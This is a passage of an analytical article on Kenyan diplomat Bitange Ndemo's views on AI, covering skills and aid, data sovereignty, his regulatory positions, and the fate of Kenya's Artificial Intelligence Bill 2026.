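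Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has been blunter than Ndemo. In August 2026 he said that jobs would be lost and that the country had to prepare workers for it, according to allAfrica's *'Jobs Will Be Lost'* (2026). Thigo also saw talent as Kenya's greatest opportunity, so the two men recommend much the same things. But Thigo acknowledges the job losses, and a government that does the same has a reason to plan for people who cannot retrain.

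Ndemo's own plan is mostly about skills. In the LinkedIn article he asked for scholarships, internships and research grants, along with tax incentives for companies that invest in AI. He complained that Africa had left this role to foreign technology giants, and he wanted public institutions to take the lead. In December 2025 he added lifelong learning, because skills now go out of date quickly. These measures are reasonable for producing AI specialists but less obviously useful to a fifty-year-old bookkeeper. Specialists may also emigrate after training. Ndemo addressed the problem of keeping young people on the continent in a January 2026 column.

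### Investment instead of aid

The language article grew out of a conference in Brussels on 22 February 2024, where Ndemo was a panellist. The Belgian and Estonian development agencies, Enabel and ESTDEV, hosted it with the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. According to D4D Hub's *Leveraging AI as a transformative tool for strategic and informed global partnerships*, the organisers wanted to learn how AI could make development work more effective and to outline a possible new programme with African partners. Ndemo wrote afterwards that Africa should concentrate on investment partnerships with the European Union because aid had not met people's expectations.

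He put it more strongly at an Africa Political Outlook summit. "The era of aid is over," he said on its AI panel, according to the organisers' admiring account, *Meeting with H.E. Bitange Ndemo, Ambassador of Kenya*. He wanted Africa to raise money at home and from its diaspora, and to deal with Europe as a business partner. He said the continent was not backward, since South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda were already using AI in health care and farming. The organisers add that Africa's abundant energy and water could give it a central place in the digital economy. Africa does have great potential for solar and hydroelectric power, but half its people still lack a reliable electricity supply, and the capital needed to develop that potential is scarce.

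The slogan has proved accurate about aid budgets. Bilateral aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 percent in one year, according to OECD figures quoted in *As International Aid Shrinks, Africa Must Become Investment Ready*. NACOSTI's *The Era of Aid or Free Money Is Gone* reports that Akinwumi Adesina, then president of the African Development Bank, drew the same conclusion from the dismantling of the American aid agency. Ndemo had asked for the change before those cuts. In a November 2025 column for Africa Solutions Media Hub, he called for a revival of Harambee, the Kenyan tradition of pooling money and labour for local projects, as protection against "the instability of external aid".

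Investment may not be able to replace aid. The Center for Global Development agrees that the period of growing aid budgets is probably over, but argues that donors should still protect basic health care and early schooling in poor countries. Because investors need a return, they may well finance a data centre near Nairobi or a Swahili voice assistant. They are unlikely to fund two things Ndemo wanted, wiring village schools and recording languages whose speakers have little money. His plans need public money, and if it does not come from Europe, it has to come from African taxpayers or from Harambee.

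Ndemo also thought AI would change diplomacy. Before September 2024 he wrote a column for Mwanaspoti, *Leveraging AI in global diplomacy*, with a Ms Njambi, second secretary at his mission. It covers software that analyses past negotiations for likely compromises, predicts whether a conflict will escalate and lets diplomats rehearse against a chatbot. The two diplomats warn against relying on it so much that human intuition and cultural understanding suffer. They give no example of an embassy using such tools and do not discuss confidentiality, an obvious worry for a small mission that would be typing its negotiating position into a foreign company's system. Their most practical suggestion is that diplomats should learn enough about AI to help write international norms for it.

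His recorded diplomacy on AI consists mainly of panels, including those at the 2024 conference and the Africa Political Outlook summit. Limbourg also lists him as a panellist at the October 2025 event organised by the policy institute ECDPM, but attributes no particular remark to him. There is no public evidence that Kenya's formal Digital Dialogue with the EU was his work, though his embassy may have helped prepare it, as embassies usually do. The dialogue, the EU's first with an African country, opened on 18 March 2026 and covers networks, AI and online government services. According to EEAS's *EU and Kenya launch first Digital Dialogue to deepen technology cooperation* (2026), Kenyan ICT minister William Kabogo and Renate Nikolay of the European Commission announced it. By then Ruto had already chosen Ndemo's successor. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026) also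 describes no role for him in the forum that Kenya, Italy and the UN's development agency held in February 2026 for about 650 people.

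## AI regulation and data ownership: his positions from 2024 to 2026

In his February 2024 article on African languages, Ndemo predicted that AI products based on African art and music would create jobs, then warned, "It is for that reason that AI regulation could now derail innovation." He named no law or rule, but he may have been thinking of the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier systems. The EU was about to adopt it, and Ndemo was an ambassador in Brussels at the time.

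Two paragraphs later he asked for "robust regulatory frameworks", and earlier in the article he had called legal safeguards for privacy, security and cultural diversity imperative. Wanting good rules is consistent with fearing bad ones, but he did not explain how to tell them apart. The taskforce he chaired had not explained this either, and had described the challenge in terms that people who want opposite laws could all accept. According to Nation's *MPs review proposed law seeking to regulate AI use*, it described the challenge in 2019 as supporting innovation and competition while protecting consumers, markets and human life.

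### The 2025 essay on AI sovereignty

Ndemo became more specific in September 2025 in *AI sovereignty in Kenya*, an essay published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He wrote it with Marine Ragnet, an AI researcher at New York University's Peace Research and Education Program. Ndemo and Ragnet (2025) argued for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the infrastructure, data, skills and rules that its use of AI depends on. They gave each proposal only a sentence or two, with no costs or timetable, so most of the practical questions remain open.

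They object mainly that foreign companies often control the data Kenyans generate and make the money from it, which they call "digital colonization". The comparison with colonial trade works only in part, because copying data, unlike exporting copper, leaves the original in place. Ndemo had made a similar point with the economist Aaron Thegeya in a chapter of *Data Governance and Policy in Africa* (2023), which Ndemo, Ndung’u and colleagues edited. Kenya mostly loses income and a say in how companies use the data.

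The essay's first proposals include data centres in Kenya, fibre networks, cloud services and edge computing (processing data on machines close to the user). The data centres need steady electricity, cooling, imported chips and customers willing to pay. Building one in Nairobi would also give Kenya only limited control over data and AI. If an American company controls the data, a 2018 law lets American authorities order the company to hand it over, wherever the servers are. A Kenyan firm that runs a downloaded foreign model on Kenyan machines keeps its data at home but has no influence over how the developer built the model. Ndemo and Ragnet want to build local capacity in steps while keeping foreign capital and partners, rather than seek complete independence, which seems realistic.

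A data cooperative lets people jointly hold their data and bargain over its use. Dairy farmers, for example, could pool their records of milk yields and cattle diseases and charge a company that wanted to use them to build an advice app. They would need a legal right to get their records from whoever holds them, a manager who can negotiate with a technology company, and rules for dividing the money. Kenya has a long tradition of farm and savings cooperatives, so the form is at least familiar.

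People also have an economic reason to bargain over their data as a group. Ndemo and Thegeya observe that one teenager's data can reveal the preferences of friends who never agreed to share anything. But this also weakens a cooperative, since a company may learn what it wants from a few non-members who give their data away.

Under benefit sharing, a company that profits from Kenyan data would return part of the gain. Governments already apply the idea to genetic resources such as medicinal plants. Someone would have to decide who contributed, what the data was worth and who gets paid. If a developer paid $10 million for data about 20 million Kenyans, each would receive 50 cents, so the money would probably do more good in a common fund. Benefit sharing is also hard to reconcile with Ndemo's earlier advice that teachers should put local material on the internet. That may improve chatbots'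 answers about Mount Kenya, but it lets developers collect the material without paying.

Ndemo and Ragnet also want Kenya to enforce algorithmic impact assessments for high-risk AI systems. These reviews, done before or during a system's use, examine the harm it might do to people. For a lending app, a reviewer might compare how often it refuses rural women and urban men who repay equally well, and record what the lender will do about any gap. The government would have to define "high-risk", and someone outside the company would need access to the system and the power to reject a poor assessment. Otherwise, companies could complete the assessments without changing anything.

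A public AI registry would list the systems in use, who runs them and for what purpose. This helps because people cannot challenge an algorithm's decision, such as refusing them a loan, if they do not know an algorithm made it. The list is cheap to set up, but keeping it complete requires agencies and companies to report every new system, and few will do so unless the law requires it.

The strictest proposal is data localisation. Ndemo and Ragnet would require sensitive health, financial and government data to stay in Kenya, which they call critical for national security. Hospitals, banks and ministries would need servers in Kenya, with backups at a second Kenyan site. The law would also need exceptions, such as for a patient who goes to India for treatment. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 already lets the minister require certain processing to take place on servers in the country, so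 part of the proposal would need no new statute.

The essay calls for Kenya to revise the "unchecked enforcement powers" of the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner so as "to enforce citizens' rights better". It is unclear whether this means that the office has too much power, as "unchecked" suggests, or that it does too little, as the stated aim suggests. The second reading fits the rest of the essay, which calls for more enforcement. The difference matters because this office would be an obvious choice to supervise both impact assessments and localisation.

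### The GITEX warning and the cable analogy

In June 2026 Ndemo spoke on the GITEX Kenya panel where he told the story of the TEAMS cable. Raikundalia gives his warning there as "Do not over-regulate AI. Do not kill the baby before it's born." This may be a paraphrase, because she presents his promise to President Kibaki as his exact words but not this warning. Capital FM also reported that month that he called over-regulation a threat to Kenya's digital finance, so she probably has the gist right.

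Much of the argument around the warning is Raikundalia's own. She, not Ndemo, compares today's consultations and risk frameworks to the stalled negotiations over the regional cable, EASSy, and describes the harms these rules anticipate as largely theoretical. She accepts that some regulation is inevitable and appropriate. Ndemo reportedly advised building infrastructure without worrying about demand, and said African countries should build it together, as Europeans had created the European Union after centuries of war. His call for joint building fits poorly with the example of Kenya's cable, which the country built after losing patience with a 23-nation project.

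The cable supports the case for building early up to a point, since Kenya laid it before anyone could be sure that people would use it, and they did. Demand for AI is less uncertain than demand for the cable was. Brian Byaruhanga works on digital rights for CIPESA, a research and advocacy group in Kampala. In *Kenya Doesn't Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap*, he cites a survey in which 42.1 percent of Kenyan adults online used AI tools, reportedly the highest rate in the world. But he stresses that they are using AI built elsewhere, so a Kenyan data centre would have to win customers from established foreign suppliers.

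Building too early is also riskier for AI data centres than for fibre cables. A cable can last about 25 years, but AI chips become outdated within a few, so a half-empty data centre loses its value much faster. Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa's savior*, suggests that spending on electricity, telecommunications and schools is safer because it would help people even if the enthusiasm for AI fades. She also warns governments not to let AI distract them from those basic needs.

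The cable has very little bearing on whether governments should hold back rules. EASSy was late because governments and companies could not agree on how to own and run it, not because a regulator was keeping a finished product off the market. Kenya could license a new data centre tomorrow and still demand an impact assessment from a lender that rents space in it. An unused cable would have wasted its owners' money, whereas a faulty diagnostic tool harms patients.

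M-Pesa would have been a better example of letting a product grow before writing its law. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom launch it in 2007 without a dedicated law, and Parliament passed a payments act only in 2011. Njuguna Ndung'u, Ndemo's co-editor on the data book, was the bank's governor in those years. But M-Pesa had a basic safeguard from the start, because the central bank monitored the service and Safaricom had to keep customers' money in a trust.

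### Do the positions fit together?

Ndemo supports impact assessments and data localisation, which are fairly demanding forms of regulation, so he cannot be against AI rules in general. The most charitable reading is that he wants light rules for small African companies that are experimenting, and firm rules for systems that can do serious harm and for foreign companies that profit from African data.

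His chapter with Thegeya supports this reading. It recommends "light-touch regulation" with regulatory sandboxes, compliance costs that small businesses can afford, and rules for new uses of data as they appear. But it also calls for everyone who handles data to be accountable, and would allow data to be shared outside Africa only with countries that comply with African rules. It cites an experiment in which 64 percent of low-income Kenyans chose a product with more privacy even though it cost 10 percent more, which suggests that poorer people also care about data protection. The book came out before any of the three statements, so Ndemo probably did not change his mind between 2024 and 2026. He seems to have held both views all along and stressed whichever suited the occasion.

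Ndemo's link with Safaricom is a reason for some caution about his preference for light regulation. The company holds data on most Kenyan adults and would benefit from light rules on how it uses that data. The book's note on him still lists a role there, though the note may have been out of date, since he had promised to leave his boards.

Storing the Kenya Open Data Initiative's data on servers in San Francisco conflicts with localisation less than it seems to. Ndemo wanted the census tables he stored there to be public, so a foreign host could not leak secrets from them, as it could from a patient's medical file. But the portal relied on an American supplier, which is the kind of dependence Ndemo warns against in his 2025 essay. He may have had no good local option in 2011. He does not mention the portal in the essay.

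His views on localisation are harder to reconcile. In their chapter, Ndemo and Thegeya call for a single African market for data and warn that localisation can slow the movement of data across borders. Two years later, Ndemo and Ragnet wanted Kenya and its neighbours to share assets and integrate their AI policies, but also wanted to keep three large categories of data within national borders. That could make it difficult for hospitals in Nairobi and Kampala to pool X-rays to train a diagnostic tool, a problem the essay does not discuss. The change of emphasis may be partly Ragnet's.

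It is also unclear which firms would be regulated lightly. The essay's leading examples of useful AI in Kenya are farming tools and credit scoring for people whom banks neglect. Small companies can make both, but bad advice can ruin a farmer's harvest and a wrong score can prevent a trader from borrowing. A rule that is light for small firms and strict for high-risk systems would therefore require both light and strict treatment of the products Ndemo likes best.

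### The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026

Kenya's Senate had to consider the same problem when Nominated Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill appeared on 19 February 2026, five months after the Brookings essay. According to iAfrica, the High Court had issued an order on 6 February in response to a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained* reports that Nyamu said the Bill would close gaps in older laws without limiting the use of AI.

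The Bill includes several of the tools that Ndemo and Ragnet proposed. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes a new AI commissioner who would sort systems into four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Companies and public bodies would have to assess a high-risk system's dangers and its effects on human rights before using it. The commissioner would keep a public register of these systems and run sandboxes, which the 2019 taskforce had also wanted. The minister would write rules on data, including localisation. The digest mentions no data cooperatives or payments for data, so the Bill would do little about who profits from data.

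High-risk systems would include those used in critical sectors such as health care, education, finance and agriculture, which would probably cover farming tools and credit scoring. Their makers would have to keep records for at least five years and file annual compliance reports, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Anyone who deployed a high-risk system without the required risk assessment could face a fine of up to five million shillings (roughly $40,000), two years in prison or both. Directors could be personally guilty if they knew of an offence and did not take proper care to prevent it.

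*Kenya's AI Bill must encourage innovation, not suffocate it* (Nyongesa, 2026) objected that the Bill borrowed heavily from the EU's AI Act and would burden small Kenyan firms, which mostly adapt imported models. Nyongesa proposed exempting start-ups with a turnover below 100 million shillings from full audits. But he also wanted foreign companies to carry out local impact assessments before deploying systems trained on Kenyan data, and suggested data cooperatives or trusts. These proposals are very close to the most charitable reading of Ndemo, and they include a threshold that a lawmaker could put into a statute. However, turnover is an imperfect measure of risk, because a tiny company can sell a dangerous medical app.

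Other critics thought the Bill was premature. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, pointed out in *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's evolving AI governance ecosystem* that the government had not finished the national AI policy it began drafting in November 2025. CIPIT also found the criteria for classifying risks unclear and asked whether the existing data protection office could do the new commissioner's job.

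Four researchers, Antony Ndolo, Kavengi Kitonga, Lynda Ouma and Paul Amayo, had made a broader case for waiting in Mwanaspoti's *Why Kenya should delay AI laws*. Ndemo did not write the article, though his columns appear on the same site. The researchers opposed an earlier draft bill from 2023, arguing that Kenya had no AI industry to regulate yet. They preferred to rely on existing consumer and data protection law and the Communications Authority's sandbox, and to write a strategy before a law. Kenya has had a strategy since 2025, so that reason for delay is now weaker.

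Byaruhanga objects that the Bill is too weak. He wants an independent authority that reviews systems before release and can halt them, which he says the Bill does not create. The commissioner could issue enforcement notices, but it is unclear whether a notice could shut a system down. The commissioner's independence is also limited, since the president could dismiss the commissioner for incompetence on a minister's recommendation. Monyango raises a similar concern in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, arguing that institutions must answer for decisions about jobs and loans even when an algorithm makes them.

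Byaruhanga also distrusts the institutions that would enforce an AI law. He cites the internet disruption during Kenya's June 2024 protests and the national human rights commission's record of at least 82 abductions and enforced disappearances of digital organisers. This is a serious problem for localisation, because keeping health and financial records in Kenya may put them beyond the reach of some foreign companies but also makes them easier for Kenyan security services to obtain. Ndemo and Ragnet discuss only the foreign threat. They also leave out the Kenyan workers who label data and moderate content for foreign AI companies, some of them for less than two dollars an hour by Byaruhanga's account.

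The Bill has since stalled. Mzalendo's parliamentary tracker, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), still listed it at second reading in August, with no recorded vote. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the Senate's ICT committee rejected it in October because the penalties were too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed and to wait for a national policy. The recommendation is to the full Senate, and a new bill would have little time before the 2027 election.

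The committee's reasoning is close to the warning Ndemo reportedly gave at GITEX, although there is no sign that he influenced it, and Raikundalia does not report him mentioning the Bill. If the Senate agrees, Kenya will avoid the over-regulation he feared, but it will have no AI law to require the assessments and public register that he and Ragnet proposed. The Data Protection Act offers some protection against automated decisions, but Ngugi still thinks there is a gap.

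### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Ndemo is not known to have commented on whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The 2025 essay, the chapter with Thegeya and the language article do not discuss either risk, but he has written thousands of articles and may have done so elsewhere. The closest known warning is the taskforce's 2019 concern about AI in weapons, which was a collective view.

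Thigo, the technology envoy, describes a related danger in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), where he says the "number one risk" is that people are handing their thinking over to machines. He is worried about dependence, rather than about people being unable to stop a powerful system. Ndemo's proposals would not do much about that second danger either. A Kenyan bank or hospital can check how a foreign model treats its customers or patients, but it usually cannot inspect how the developer trained the model or find out everything the model can do.
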